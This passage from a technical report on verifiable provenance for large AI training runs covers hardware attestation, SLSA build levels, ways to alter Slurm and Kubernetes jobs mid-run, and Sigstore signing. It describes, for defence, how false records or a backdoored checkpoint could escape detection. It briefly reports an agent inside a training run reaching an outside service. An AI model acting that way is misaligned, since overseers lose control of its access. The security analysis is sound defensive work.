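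Two of the improvements that Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest would still allow false records. Storing the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing its key, would prevent theft of the key, but malicious code in the worker could still use the device to sign a false record. If each approved organisation controlled its own signing key, as they also suggest, it could sign a false record of its own model, which is the problem that the neutral platform was meant to solve.

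Another proposal is to list digests of the worker's code in the bill of materials. A compromised worker could report the digests of the original code, so a reliable measurement has to come from outside the worker.

### Measurements from the processor

Atlas gets that measurement from a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates a workload from whoever operates the machine. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine. It encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host's software never has, and signs a measurement of what the virtual machine loaded at launch. A remote verifier can trace that signature to Intel.

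Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the compute provider, the hub that distributes the model and even the model's producer may be dishonest. They trust the hardware, the verifiers and the service that stores the records.

Before a pipeline step uses a file, the Atlas sidecar hashes the file and calls a verification service, which checks who signed the file's record, whether the file's digest matches a known good value, and whether its history is acceptable. The pipeline's code then runs inside the TDX virtual machine, while a separate service collects the TDX measurements for the sidecar. During training, Atlas also records changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration.

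At the end of the step, Atlas signs a "transformation attestation" with a key generated inside the trusted environment. The attestation contains digests of the inputs, the outputs, and each input's own attestation. A verifier can follow these digests from the finished model back to the original dataset. Atlas stores the attestations in an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's tamper-evident log, which checks the signature and the measurements before accepting an entry.

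If this works, a customer does not have to rely on a cloud provider's description of its own machines. A SageMaker job record, for example, is only as reliable as AWS, while a TDX measurement carries a signature that the provider cannot produce by itself.

The prototype does not yet offer that independence, because Spoczynski and colleagues put the verification service inside the sidecar that creates the records, for ease of implementation. A customer who distrusts the provider would want to run the verification elsewhere.

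Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The reranker test ran on Intel Xeon processors and used Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B as base models. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from generating the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching cut it by up to half. They call these tests preliminary, and results from models of this size are weak evidence of the overhead for a 1.28 TB checkpoint.

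The prototype also left out GPU attestation. Atlas protects data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU, but TDX measures only the CPU's side. In the example job, a verifier would therefore have no hardware evidence about the GPUs, which do almost all the arithmetic that changes the weights.

### What a hardware attestation proves

SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* calls the signed evidence a "quote". A quote contains measurements, hashes of components such as the operating system and the root filesystem. It can also contain a nonce, a random number from the verifier that prevents reuse of an old quote. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for an approved image. If they match, a genuine processor started that image with its protections on.

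The quote does not prove what the software did afterwards. Like an image digest, the measurements in the example job would cover Python and the training framework but not the researcher's code on the shared filesystem. Python would have the same measurement whether it ran the reviewed script or one that also read the extra data file.

Building the training code into the image would help here too, or a program in the image could hash the code before running it and include the digest in the signed evidence. Either way, the verifier would learn exactly which code ran, but not whether it was safe. A malicious data file might also exploit a bug in approved code without invalidating the quote, because the quote describes the starting state.

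Hardware attestation lets a remote verifier check that the machine loaded the software that enforces AIBoMGen's restrictions on its users, but it does not replace those restrictions. Vandendriessche and colleagues plan for attestation, since their worker could later run inside a trusted execution environment without a change to the record's format.

Vandendriessche and colleagues say that AICert, from Mithril Security, already combines the two ideas. It fine-tunes models inside one predefined container and uses boot measurements from a trusted platform module (a security chip) to tie the configuration and dataset digests to the resulting weights. They say it reveals little about what happens while the job runs.

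Laminator, by Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, uses trusted execution environments to back claims about a model's properties, such as how it was trained or how it behaves. Spoczynski and colleagues consider it complementary to Atlas. A signed claim about a model's accuracy could accompany the record of how the model was made, but could not replace it.

Hardware evidence also has limits. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that Intel's trusted environments have a history of side-channel vulnerabilities, which let an attacker infer secrets from effects such as timing. SLSA's draft and Atlas leave side-channel and physical attacks out of scope. Physical attacks matter most when a company trains on its own cluster, because a customer who distrusts the company must consider that its staff can open the servers.

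### Confidential computing on GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, available on the H100 and the newer B200, extends the protected area to the GPU. A CPU environment such as TDX runs the virtual machine that controls the GPUs, and each GPU encrypts its traffic with the CPU and with other GPUs. A verifier then needs a TDX quote for the virtual machine and an attestation report for the GPUs. Some cloud customers can rent this combination. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) noted that Azure had recently begun to offer it.

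Encryption adds a lot of overhead when GPUs share their results. Lee and colleagues studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs add up their gradients, the proposed changes to the weights, at every step. The GPUs are usually arranged in a ring. Each of the N GPUs splits its gradients into N pieces, then sends and receives one piece at a time in 2(N − 1) rounds. A ring of 4 GPUs needs 6 rounds, and a single ring of all 512 GPUs in the example would need 1,022.

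In each round, every GPU has to encrypt and authenticate the piece it sends, then decrypt and check the piece it receives. The total data each GPU sends hardly grows with N, since the pieces get smaller, but the number of encrypted messages grows. PyTorch further increases the number of messages by exchanging gradients in many small batches, which normally saves time because the GPUs can communicate while they compute.

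Lee and colleagues reported that, with protection on, each training step on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times. At that rate, the example job would take about 121 days instead of 40.

More recent results are much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

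| Training job on eight B200 GPUs | Step time without protection | Step time with protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs, since the arithmetic ran at full speed. Their jobs divided a model among the GPUs, while Lee and colleagues gave each GPU a full copy. The difference between the two studies therefore does not measure how much the hardware improved. A 13% increase would add about five days and 64,000 GPU-hours to the example job.

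That figure would cover only the traffic inside each server. Clusters normally let a network card read GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA, but confidential mode blocks it on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested. Data has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. The encrypted link between each CPU and GPU carried about 10 GB per second, and more CPU threads did not speed it up. One GPU's 2.5 GB share of a checkpoint would take a quarter of a second to cross that link, which is fine every few hours, but exchanging gradients with other nodes at every step could be a serious problem.

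Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, the cost of attestation, or whether the protection withstands an attack. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected area, once hardware and drivers support it. Until someone publishes measurements for a job on dozens of servers, the company would have to run its own trial before committing 64 nodes to this mode.

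### SLSA's draft for attested build environments

SLSA's Build Track assumes that the build environment is trustworthy and does not require anyone to check it. The draft Build Environment track would close this gap with three levels of evidence about the machine. All three levels still require trust in the platform's control plane.

| Draft level | What it requires | What else the verifier trusts |
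|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signed provenance for the virtual machine or container image, which the platform checks before starting it | All the infrastructure under the build platform |
| 2 | A signed quote for the environment's starting state, which the platform checks and ties to the build's identifier | The host software that takes the measurements, often a cloud provider's |
| 3 | Measurements from trusted hardware, which also cover the host software | The hardware and its manufacturer |

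SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* requires a platform to meet Build Level 3 before it can reach the track's Level 2 or 3. A company therefore could not reach those levels by buying attested servers instead of building a control plane that generates and signs provenance. A proposed revision would connect the two tracks explicitly by including the results of the environment checks in the build's provenance at the top level.

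The draft describes Level 3 as evidence of continuous integrity for the environment's whole lifetime, because the processor keeps protecting the memory after launch. Level 3 does not check the running code. SLSA is considering a fourth level that would check the software's integrity during a build.

Much of this does not yet fit the example job. The draft covers only hosted platforms and leaves builds that run directly on a physical machine, as many Slurm jobs do, to a possible later version. Its section on distributed builds contains only the word "TODO". SLSA's *Current activities* also warns that the requirements may change significantly.

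### What 64 nodes would have to attest together

Spoczynski and colleagues list some of the missing pieces as future work, including attestation across nodes and checks on the messages that nodes exchange. For the example job, suppose each node runs one protected virtual machine with 8 GPUs. The run would start with 64 CPU quotes and 512 GPU reports, but 576 valid signatures would not prove that the machines had worked on the same job. The evidence would also have to establish the following:

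- All 64 nodes started the approved image. One altered node could corrupt the whole model, since every node contributes to the shared gradients.
- The nodes exchanged data only with each other. Each node could generate a key inside its protected environment, include the public half in its quote, and use the key to set up encrypted connections. Otherwise, the operator could add an unmeasured machine or change gradients on the network.
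- Every quote belongs to this run. The quotes should include the same job identifier and a fresh nonce, and the nodes should account for process numbers 0 to 511 exactly once.
- The nodes used the same code and configuration, and read only the listed data.
- The final list of 512 checkpoint digests came from those processes.

A program has to collect this evidence and combine it into one record. If the company's own signing service does this, a customer has to trust the company again. The company could instead run the collecting program in a protected environment and publish its code. A customer could then check the program's attestation quote and read the code to confirm that it rejects any node with missing or incorrect evidence.

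The set of machines may also change during the run. If a node failed on day 12, its replacement would have to pass the same checks before receiving any data, and the record would have to show which nodes took part at each stage. The job would then reload its last checkpoint from storage outside the protected memory. Each process would have to compare its 2.5 GB share with the digest signed when the job saved the checkpoint. Otherwise, a storage administrator could swap the weights halfway through training without invalidating any attestation quote.

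## Who can change a training job after it is submitted

A run can be altered in many ways after it starts, including by swapping a checkpoint in storage. Each candidate for the build platform takes at least part of its record from the researcher's submission: Slurm keeps the script, Kubernetes keeps the job object, and SageMaker keeps the request. That record accurately describes the finished model only if nothing that matters changed while the job was queued or during the 40 days of training. Whether a verifier can assume this depends on who can access the job in that time and whether the platform records what they do.

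### Two SLSA rules for a long build

SLSA Build Level 3 requires the list of external parameters to be complete. It also lets the platform open a service that allows remote influence only if the provenance captures what comes through it. If the platform provides a way into a running job, it must therefore either close it or record what comes through it.

These rules are easier to follow for a ten-minute build, since few people have a reason to log in to it. A 40-day run needs people to watch it, restart it and sometimes correct it. SLSA's vocabulary does not fit such a run well, because SLSA defines external parameters as the inputs the control plane uses to initialize the build. The remote-influence rule extends the term to cover changes that arrive weeks later.

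The rule applies to services that the platform opens, which clearly include a browser shell that a cloud provider offers. It probably does not apply to a network port that the researcher's own code opens, because Level 3 places no requirements on the build itself and allows outside influence that the build requests. SLSA's assessors should still ask whether build environments can open network services, and how the platform prevents interference through those services.

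Shared storage is harder to classify. SLSA treats a reference to an artifact, such as a repository address, as an external parameter and the artifact itself as a dependency, and the provenance need not list dependencies in full. A company could therefore argue that recording the path to the configuration file is enough. But the platform attaches that filesystem to all 64 nodes, and people can write to it while the job runs, which looks much like a service that allows remote influence. This stricter reading is more useful to a verifier because the file at a path can change before a program next opens it, whereas a repository address with a commit identifies an exact text.

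The researcher in the example fits what SLSA calls a project maintainer, who can change the configuration of the build under attack and start other builds.

### Slurm jobs in the queue and on the nodes

Researchers can edit their own Slurm jobs after submission. According to SchedMD's manual for *scontrol*, the command that makes these edits, most fields can change only while a job is pending, or waiting in the queue. Account coordinators, who manage a group's share of the cluster, can also edit jobs in that account. Privileged users can edit any job without the usual policy limits.

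Most of the editable fields, such as priority, time limit and number of nodes, affect scheduling. The manual lists no field for replacing the batch script. But the working directory can be changed while the job is pending, and SchedMD warns that the job may then fail to launch if it relies on relative paths. If the new directory contains files with the same names, the job will launch and use those files instead, so the same script can start a different training program.

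The researcher can still shrink a running job by giving up nodes. This changes the world size, which affects the order of the data in the same way as losing a node. The `scontrol` command shows only a job's current values, so a signing service that reads the job only at the end could miss an edit. The service should copy the job's values each time it starts.

Requeuing puts a running, suspended or finished batch job back into the pending state. Slurm can do this automatically after a node failure or when a higher-priority job takes the nodes, and an administrator can do it after maintenance. The batch script then runs again from the beginning under the same job ID, according to SchedMD's *sbatch*. By default, one failed node ends the whole allocation, so a run that uses 64 nodes for 40 days is likely to restart at least once.

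Slurm copies only the batch script at submission, so a requeued job reads everything else again from wherever the script points. The job's working directory also becomes editable again while the job is pending. Slurm's accounting records each attempt. The `BatchFlag` field, which users cannot edit, rises above 1 when Slurm requeues a job after a failure, so a signing service could use it to detect restarts.

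A researcher can avoid a requeue by submitting the job with `--no-kill`. The job then survives the loss of a node, and the researcher can start new steps on the remaining nodes. A step is a set of processes that Slurm starts inside a job's allocation. Training resumes within the same attempt, and Slurm records an extra step instead of a restart.

People can also enter a running job by starting a new step in it. NHR@KIT, a high-performance computing centre in Karlsruhe, documents how to open a shell this way, for example to troubleshoot the job. A support engineer explains in SchedMD's *Ticket 11863* that steps have not shared processors by default since Slurm 20.11. A user therefore has to add the `--overlap` option to enter a busy job. The option manages resources and is not a security barrier. Slurm's accounting lists the new step and its times, but not the commands typed into the shell.

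### Live Kubernetes pods

Admission plugins can rewrite a Kubernetes job after a researcher submits it and before it starts. They also run on every new pod. If a node failed on day 12 and administrators had changed a plugin since day 1, the replacement pod could differ from the other 63.

After a pod starts, Kubernetes allows fewer changes to it than Slurm allows to a job. Kubernetes' *Pods* lists the few fields that an ordinary update can change: the container images, two time limits, the conditions that delay a pod's placement, and the list of node restrictions that the pod tolerates, which can only grow. The command, environment variables and volumes stay the same for the life of the pod. The image matters most for training, because changing it makes the node agent pull the new image and update the container.

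People can make some other changes through subresources, which are separate parts of the API with their own permissions. One lets them change a container's processor and memory limits. Another lets them add an ephemeral container, a temporary container for debugging a live pod. This container shares the pod's network and, depending on its settings, may be able to see the training processes.

Kubernetes keeps a counter called `generation` for each pod. It starts at 1 and rises with every update to the editable fields. The company's signing service could record the counter for all 64 pods when training starts and check it again at the end. A higher number would show that someone had edited a pod, but identifying the editor and the change would require the audit log.

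The `kubectl exec` command runs a program, such as a shell, inside a live container without editing the pod, so the counter does not rise. The request goes through the API server. If administrators have turned on the audit log, it can record who opened the session, in which pod, and with which command, but not what the person typed afterwards.

Some changes happen outside the pod altogether:

- A ConfigMap is an object that holds settings, which a pod can mount as files. When someone edits the ConfigMap, Kubernetes normally updates the mounted files in running pods. Settings that enter as environment variables stay the same until the container restarts.
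- Moving an image tag changes what a replacement pod runs, as described earlier.
- Editing the template from which a controller creates pods has no effect on existing pods but can affect their replacements. Each type of object has its own rules for this.
- An administrator of a node can create static pods there, which the node agent manages without the API server.

### Shared files and new workers

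A framework usually reads its configuration when it starts, and Python loads most code at the same time. If someone edits those files during training, the 512 running processes keep using the versions in memory. The edit takes effect at the next restart, which may not involve the scheduler because `torchrun` can restart crashed processes itself. Edits to data files can affect the job without a restart, since the processes open those files throughout the run.

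A file's owner can reset its last-modified time, so there may be no reliable evidence of an edit unless the storage system keeps its own audit log or snapshots.

The launcher also controls which processes take part in training. With `torchrun`, the processes find one another through a rendezvous service. The researcher can set a range, such as 60 to 64 nodes, so that training continues after a failure and expands when replacements arrive. Whenever a node joins or leaves, `torchrun` stops all the processes, renumbers them and restarts them with the new world size, and they read the code and configuration again.

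PyTorch's developers designed the rendezvous service for trusted internal networks, so the cluster's network rules largely determine who can join a job. One altered worker could corrupt the whole model. The launcher logs changes to the worker group, but it runs under the researcher's account, so the researcher could alter the log. The scheduler records which nodes it allocated but not which processes joined the group. To isolate overlapping builds, as Level 3 requires, the platform would have to stop one job's workers from reaching another's rendezvous address.

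### Managed services

Managed training services remove the need for some of this access, since the researcher has no cluster to log in to. They still offer interactive shells, and on SageMaker an update call can turn one on while the job is training. The provider opens these shells, so SLSA's remote-influence rule applies to them directly. To claim Level 3, a provider would have to refuse to open them or record every session in the provenance. A command log stored in the customer's account would not be enough, because the verifier may never see it.

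The provider's own staff may also be able to reach the machines. Customers usually cannot see the internal logs that would record this.

### Where each change would show

| Change | Who can make it | Where it leaves a record | Would the scheduler or pipeline controller detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a pending Slurm job | Researcher, account coordinator, infrastructure admin | The job's current values, without a history | The scheduler would; a pipeline controller would have to compare values |
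| Requeue a Slurm job | Usually the researcher; infrastructure admin; Slurm itself | Accounting, as a further attempt | The scheduler would |
| Open a shell as a new Slurm step | Researcher, infrastructure admin | Accounting lists the step but not the commands | The scheduler would detect the step only |
| Rewrite a job at admission | Infrastructure admin | Audit log, at its most detailed level | Kubernetes stores only the rewritten version |
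| Edit a live pod or add an ephemeral container | Anyone with that permission | Pod object, generation counter, audit log | The API server would; a pipeline controller probably not |
| Run `kubectl exec` | Anyone with that permission | Audit log shows the session but not what people type | No |
| Move an image tag | Anyone who can write to the registry | Image digest in each new pod's status | Only by comparing digests |
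| Edit a ConfigMap | Anyone with that permission | Audit log | No, since the pod only names the ConfigMap |
| Edit shared code or configuration | Researcher, infrastructure admin, others with write access | Modification time; storage logs, if the site keeps them | No |
| Join through the rendezvous service | Anyone the network rules allow | The launcher's log | No, unless the scheduler also allocated the node |
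| Open a cloud shell | Researcher, customer's admins | Job record for the setting; optional logs for the commands | The provider's control plane would detect the setting |
| Log in to a cloud host | Provider | The provider's internal logs | Unlikely |

The entries for logs assume that administrators have turned logging on, and that nobody who made the change can also edit the log.

### An edit on day 11

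Suppose the training loss in the example job becomes unstable, and on day 11 the researcher lowers the learning rate in the configuration file on the shared filesystem. The edit doesn't affect training, because the 512 processes already have the old settings in memory.

At the end of day 12, a node fails. Slurm ends the allocation and requeues the job. The same batch script starts again, loads the most recent checkpoint and reads the edited file. Training continues for 28 more days, so 70% of the run, or about 344,000 GPU-hours, uses settings that are not in the submission record.

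Slurm's records would correctly show the original script and command, a failed node and a second attempt, but not the change to the learning rate. If a Tekton task had submitted the job, the task's signed provenance would also be correct but omit that change. An experiment tracker would probably show the new learning rate, but only as the researcher's own claim.

In SLSA's notation, the job began with parameters P and finished with parameters P′. The resulting checkpoint, Z, differs from both X, which P would have produced, and Y, which P′ would have produced. Provenance that lists only P or only P′ is therefore false for Z. An accurate record has to include both sets of parameters and the point where the job switched from P to P′.

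The switch from the old settings to the new ones belongs at the training step of the checkpoint that the job reloaded, not at the date of the edit or the time of the failure. If the last checkpoint was three hours old when the node failed, the job repeated those three hours under the new settings, and the original work from those hours did not reach the final model.

The researcher in this example had a good reason for the edit, but the Slurm and Tekton records would look the same if the edit had instead added the data file that trains the model to misbehave.

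### Freezing the inputs

The company could prevent the unrecorded change by freezing the inputs. The platform would compute digests of the code and configuration at submission and check them before every start. On day 12 the digest of the configuration file would not match, and the platform would refuse to start the job.

In Slurm, an administrator can place a hold on a running job without stopping it. The hold sets the job's priority to zero, so if Slurm later requeues the job, it waits in the queue until someone releases it. The researcher cannot release an administrator's hold. A program could compare the digests and release the job automatically if they match, so an ordinary node failure at night would not need a person. If they did not match and nobody was available for eight hours, the delay would waste 4,096 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of the run, assuming no other job used the nodes.

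Kubernetes lets users mark a ConfigMap as immutable. Slurm's `srun` has a `--bcast` option that copies the executable to every node at launch, according to SchedMD. But for a Python job, the executable is usually the Python interpreter, so the training script and configuration would still come from shared storage.

Freezing a job's inputs mainly burdens people who need to change them for a good reason, such as to lower the learning rate, skip a corrupted data file or fix a bug that crashes the job every few days. Each change requires a new job that starts from the last checkpoint and has its own provenance. After five changes, a verifier would have to check six provenance records and the checkpoint digests that connect them. Each new job might also have to wait in the queue unless the company had reserved the nodes.

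Freezing would probably still suit the example job best, because each record would describe a build with one fixed set of parameters, as SLSA's definitions assume.

### Recording each change

SLSA's remote-influence rule also allows the platform to record changes instead of preventing them. For the example job, `externalParameters` would contain the digests of the original and edited configurations and the training step at which the edit took effect. The job could keep its identity and stay on the same nodes.

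The control plane has to record changes to a submitted job's settings, and researchers must have no other way to change those settings. A list of changes written by the researcher would be no better than the framework's own metadata. Researchers would send each change to a service, which would check their permission, store the new configuration and restart the job with it. This slows down urgent fixes, and if the service fails at night, operators must either wait or change the job directly and leave a gap in the record.

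Recording works well for changes with a simple form. The company could decide in advance that the learning rate may fall to a tenth of its original value, or that the job may skip files from the approved datasets. A verifier could then check every change automatically.

A log of an interactive shell session would be useful to someone investigating a problem, but it would be of little use in a release gate. The log might contain hundreds of commands, and one of them might run a script whose contents the log does not include. It would also be very hard to define in advance what a good debugging session should look like.

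### Forbidding access

The company could also block access to the running job. On Kubernetes, administrators can withhold permission to use `kubectl exec`, add ephemeral containers or update pods. On cloud services, they can block shell access. This is harder on Slurm because the same command, `srun`, starts both the training processes and the shells.

Losing shell access would hurt most when something goes wrong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's help page *How to Run Overlap Jobs in SLURM* (2024) gives monitoring and debugging as examples of why users need to enter a running allocation. In a training job, one stalled process can halt all 512, since they wait for one another at every step. An operator with no shell might have to restart the job without learning the cause, and each hour spent guessing would waste 512 GPU-hours.

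Forbidding restarts would be worse. Slurm's `--no-requeue` option prevents Slurm from requeuing a job after a node failure and administrators from restarting it after planned maintenance. With this option set, the failure on day 12 would have stopped the run until someone submitted a new job. The option is also unreliable as a security measure, because a cluster-wide setting can override it and `torchrun` can still restart processes within the job.

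Keeping people out also does not prevent influence that begins inside the job. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent inside one of its training runs had reached an outside service. Level 3 does not forbid this, so the company would need its own network restrictions.

As a compromise, the platform could give operators diagnostic tools that report the state of each process and GPU on all 64 nodes but accept no commands from the researcher. For emergencies, it could allow a shell, record that someone opened it, and sign later checkpoints under a different `builder.id` with a lower Build Level. If an operator opened a shell on day 20, checkpoints saved before then would keep their level. Once the operator had found the fault, the company could start a new job from the last of those checkpoints, but it would have to repeat the training done since then.

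## Where the signature can come from

Once someone opens a shell, giving later checkpoints a lower Build Level works only if that person can't sign under the original `builder.id`. SLSA therefore recommends that a platform with several modes use a separate signing identity for each. These identities protect the record only if the researcher's code can't use them, so the company has to decide where its signer runs.

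### What the Level 3 rule excludes

At Build Level 3, the tenant's steps must not have access to the signing key or any other secret that authenticates the provenance. Only the platform's own service account may access the secure system that stores these secrets.

Because the build environment spans all 64 nodes, the example job's key can't be in the researcher's container on any of them. A file on the shared filesystem is also a poor place for it, because every node mounts that filesystem and an intruder with root on one node might be able to read it. If the signer runs on a GPU node beside the researcher's container, the key is only as safe as the container's isolation. SLSA's catalogue of threats includes this case, in which the control plane generates the provenance but a build breaks out of its container and reaches the signing material.

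The signer needs both a protected key and its own source of information about the job, because Level 3 requires the control plane to generate or verify almost every field. A service on another machine that signed any text the job sent would keep its key safe but would still sign false records. The signer should therefore run on a machine with no tenant code, under an account that tenants can't use, and read facts about the job from the platform's records.

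### Workload identity

Many signers no longer hold a permanent key. They use workload identity, a short-lived credential that the infrastructure issues to a running program. On Kubernetes, a program gets one as follows:

1. The pod's description names a service account, which is an identity for programs.
2. The node agent asks the API server for a token for that account. Under Kubernetes' *KEP-1205*, the design proposal for these tokens, a node agent may ask only on behalf of pods on its own node, and each token must belong to a particular pod.
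3. The API server signs a token that contains the cluster's issuer address, the intended recipient (called the audience), an expiry time, the service account, and the pod's name and unique ID.
4. The node agent writes the token to a file in the container and replaces it before it expires.
5. The recipient checks the token against the public keys that the cluster publishes.

Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that any process in a pod can use the pod's service account. In the example job, that includes the training script and every package it imports. Another reason to keep the signer off the GPU nodes is that an attacker with root on the signer's node could use the node agent's credentials to request the signer's token.

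Cloud providers accept these tokens through workload identity federation. Once administrators configure a cloud account to trust the cluster's issuer, a pod can exchange its token for temporary cloud credentials. Red Hat's *Using bound service account tokens* describes this for AWS and Google Cloud. The company could use these credentials to let the job write to one checkpoint folder without storing a cloud password on the cluster. Google's virtual machines have a similar feature without Kubernetes. Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, automatically finds the machine's service account through the metadata server, a local address that supplies settings and credentials. Unless administrators block that address, a training script on the machine could sign under the same account.

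SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs across clusters and clouds. Each name begins with a trust domain, usually the organisation's domain name. SPIRE, which Tekton plans to use for signing its results, implements the standard with a central server and an agent on each node. The agent first proves to the server which machine it is running on. When a program asks for an identity, the agent looks up the process in the operating system and compares its properties, such as its user, service account or container image, with entries that administrators have registered. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate or token.

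SPIRE would suit the signer well, because administrators could reserve the signer's identity for one container image. It would do less for the training job, because the reviewed script and an altered script on the shared filesystem would run in the same image and get the same identity.

Slurm appears to have no direct counterpart to a service-account token. Its MUNGE credentials identify a Unix user, who may have several jobs running. A SPIRE agent on a Slurm node could check the user and the program's path, but it would need an extra plugin to confirm the job number. Alternatively, the company's prolog script, which runs as root, could request a token from an identity service that checks the job number with Slurm's controller, but the company would have to build that service.

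### Keyless signing

Sigstore turns a workload identity into a signature without a permanent key:

1. The signer gets a token whose audience is "sigstore".
2. It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *A Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*.
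4. The signer signs the provenance and discards the private key.
5. The signer submits the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which records the time.
6. A verifier later checks the signature, the identity in the certificate, and that the signing took place within the 10 minutes.

The verifier can still check the signature years later, since the certificate had to be valid only at the time of signing. The signer should finish hashing the files before it requests a certificate, because one program would need about 21 minutes to hash the example checkpoint, as estimated earlier, and the certificate would expire before then.

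Whether the company can use the public service depends on where its cluster runs. Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* lists Kubernetes clusters on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as accepted issuers. Sigstore's documentation describes wildcard address patterns, including one for Amazon's managed clusters in any region, so Sigstore does not review each cluster individually. Chainguard, a software security company, reports in *keyless signing with tekton on aks* that Fulcio accepts any managed cluster on Azure.

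Because of this openness, a verifier who checks only the main identity in a certificate could accept an attacker's signature. For a Kubernetes program, that identity consists of a namespace and a service account name, and does not include the cluster. Suppose the company's signer uses the account `signer` in the namespace `provenance`. An attacker could rent a cluster, create the same two names and get a certificate with the same main identity. The certificates would differ in the issuer, a separate field that Sigstore's *oid-info.md* documents. Mishaev counts weak trust roots of this general kind among the obstacles to Level 3.

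The public Fulcio service is harder to use from a company's own cluster. Self-managed clusters often have no public issuer address, although administrators can configure one, according to *Support for cross-cloud*, a guide from the Kubernetes deployment tool Flux. Someone would also have to add the address to Fulcio's list of issuers by changing a configuration file in its repository. A comment in Sigstore's *fulcio_config_test.go* (2024) indicates that the public service uses that file directly. In *Keyless Sign OIDC Providers* (alecrevangelista, 2024), a user reported that Fulcio accepted a token from an Amazon cluster but refused one from the company's own identity system. Sigstore also supports SPIFFE issuers, but it has to configure each one with its trust domain.

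A company can run its own copy of Sigstore instead. Red Hat sells a version in which administrators list the issuers they accept, and GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* shows how a build job can get a certificate from a private Fulcio. This would be the natural choice for the example job on a Slurm cluster with a company-built identity service.

Confidentiality is another reason to run a private copy. An entry in the public log would reveal the cluster's issuer address, the signer's account and the time of signing, so a competitor could learn when a training run finished. SLSA recommends logs because they help an organisation notice when someone has stolen its signing identity. It suggests timestamping services where a public record isn't appropriate.

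A private log needs careful configuration if auditors are to use it to find unexpected signatures. GitLab warns that, in one configuration, Rekor stops returning its older entries after a restart and begins numbering again from zero, while signing continues to work. An auditor would then see only the recent signatures.

### What a signature from inside the job proves

If the example job ran on a rented Kubernetes cluster, the researcher could probably sign without help from an administrator. The pod's description can request a token for the audience "sigstore", and the training script can send that token to Fulcio. The signature would be valid and would show that a process with access to the pod's service account signed the statement, but the statement could still be false, as in the earlier forgery.

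The certificate would not even identify the run. Fulcio reads the pod's name and unique ID in the token but leaves them out of the certificate's main identity. Sigstore advises new issuers against identifiers that change with every run, because people could not write a stable rule about which identities to accept. Two training jobs under one service account would have the same main identity, and the run number in the statement would be only the signing process's claim.

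In GitHub Actions, the identity carries more information. The certificate names a particular workflow file and version, which may be a shared workflow that many projects call. SLSA's sample configuration for verifiers lists one such workflow, a provenance generator, as trusted up to Level 3. A project can call the generator but cannot change its steps, so the verifier can learn from the identity which code produced the record. A Kubernetes service account doesn't identify the code, because different programs can run under it.

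The company could get a similar guarantee with an admission rule that lets only the approved signing image and command run under the signer's account. It should also give that account its own namespace, because anyone who can create pods in a namespace can normally use any service account there. Tekton Chains separates its signer from the build in this way.

### Model signatures

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, separates three kinds of signed claim about a model:

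| Kind of claim | What identity A signs |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest |
| Provenance | Process P made model X from inputs I |
| Property | Model X has a stated property, such as a benchmark score |

OpenSSF's `model-signing` library produces signed integrity claims. It hashes a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so the example checkpoint would need one signature instead of 512. A verifier hashes the files again, or only the ones they need, and compares the results with the manifest. According to CoSAI, the developers aim to support signed provenance in future releases.

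An integrity claim does not cover the build process or its inputs, so it cannot replace build provenance. The checkpoint with the hidden behaviour could have a valid model signature.

CoSAI leaves verifiers to decide which identities they trust, and to reduce that trust when a claim turns out to be false. This is reasonable for published software that many people can inspect, but weaker for model weights, where a false claim about the training data might never be discovered. CoSAI also argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement would have to compromise several parties, such as the system that makes the claim and the one that issues certificates. With keyless signing inside the job, attackers don't need to compromise the certificate issuer, because Fulcio will issue a genuine certificate to any process that presents the job's token.

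CoSAI's more useful advice here is to sign as early as possible and again at publication, since an insider could change the model between the end of training and its release. If the two manifests for the example checkpoint differed, the company would have to explain why. Conversion to another file format could be a good reason, but it would need its own provenance.

Hashing can be slow enough to discourage people from checking models often. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the work to the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi wanted users to be able to verify a model every time they load it, partly because of insider attacks such as an intern's sabotage of models at ByteDance. Common hash functions process a file from beginning to end, while Sentry hashes blocks of data in parallel and combines the results, for example in a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes pairs of digests until one remains. Gan and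 Ghodsi report hashing models up to 269 times as fast as a CPU baseline. Sentry can also record a digest for each layer, so an auditor could check that fine-tuning changed only certain layers.

Sentry assumes that the person who signs is honest and has a secure machine. It copies the private key into GPU memory and signs there. In the example job, the researcher's code controls those GPUs, so this arrangement would break the Level 3 rule. The company could still hash on the GPU and send the digests to a signer elsewhere. It could also use attested hardware that releases a key only to approved software, but that would add the requirements described earlier.

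### Four places for the signer

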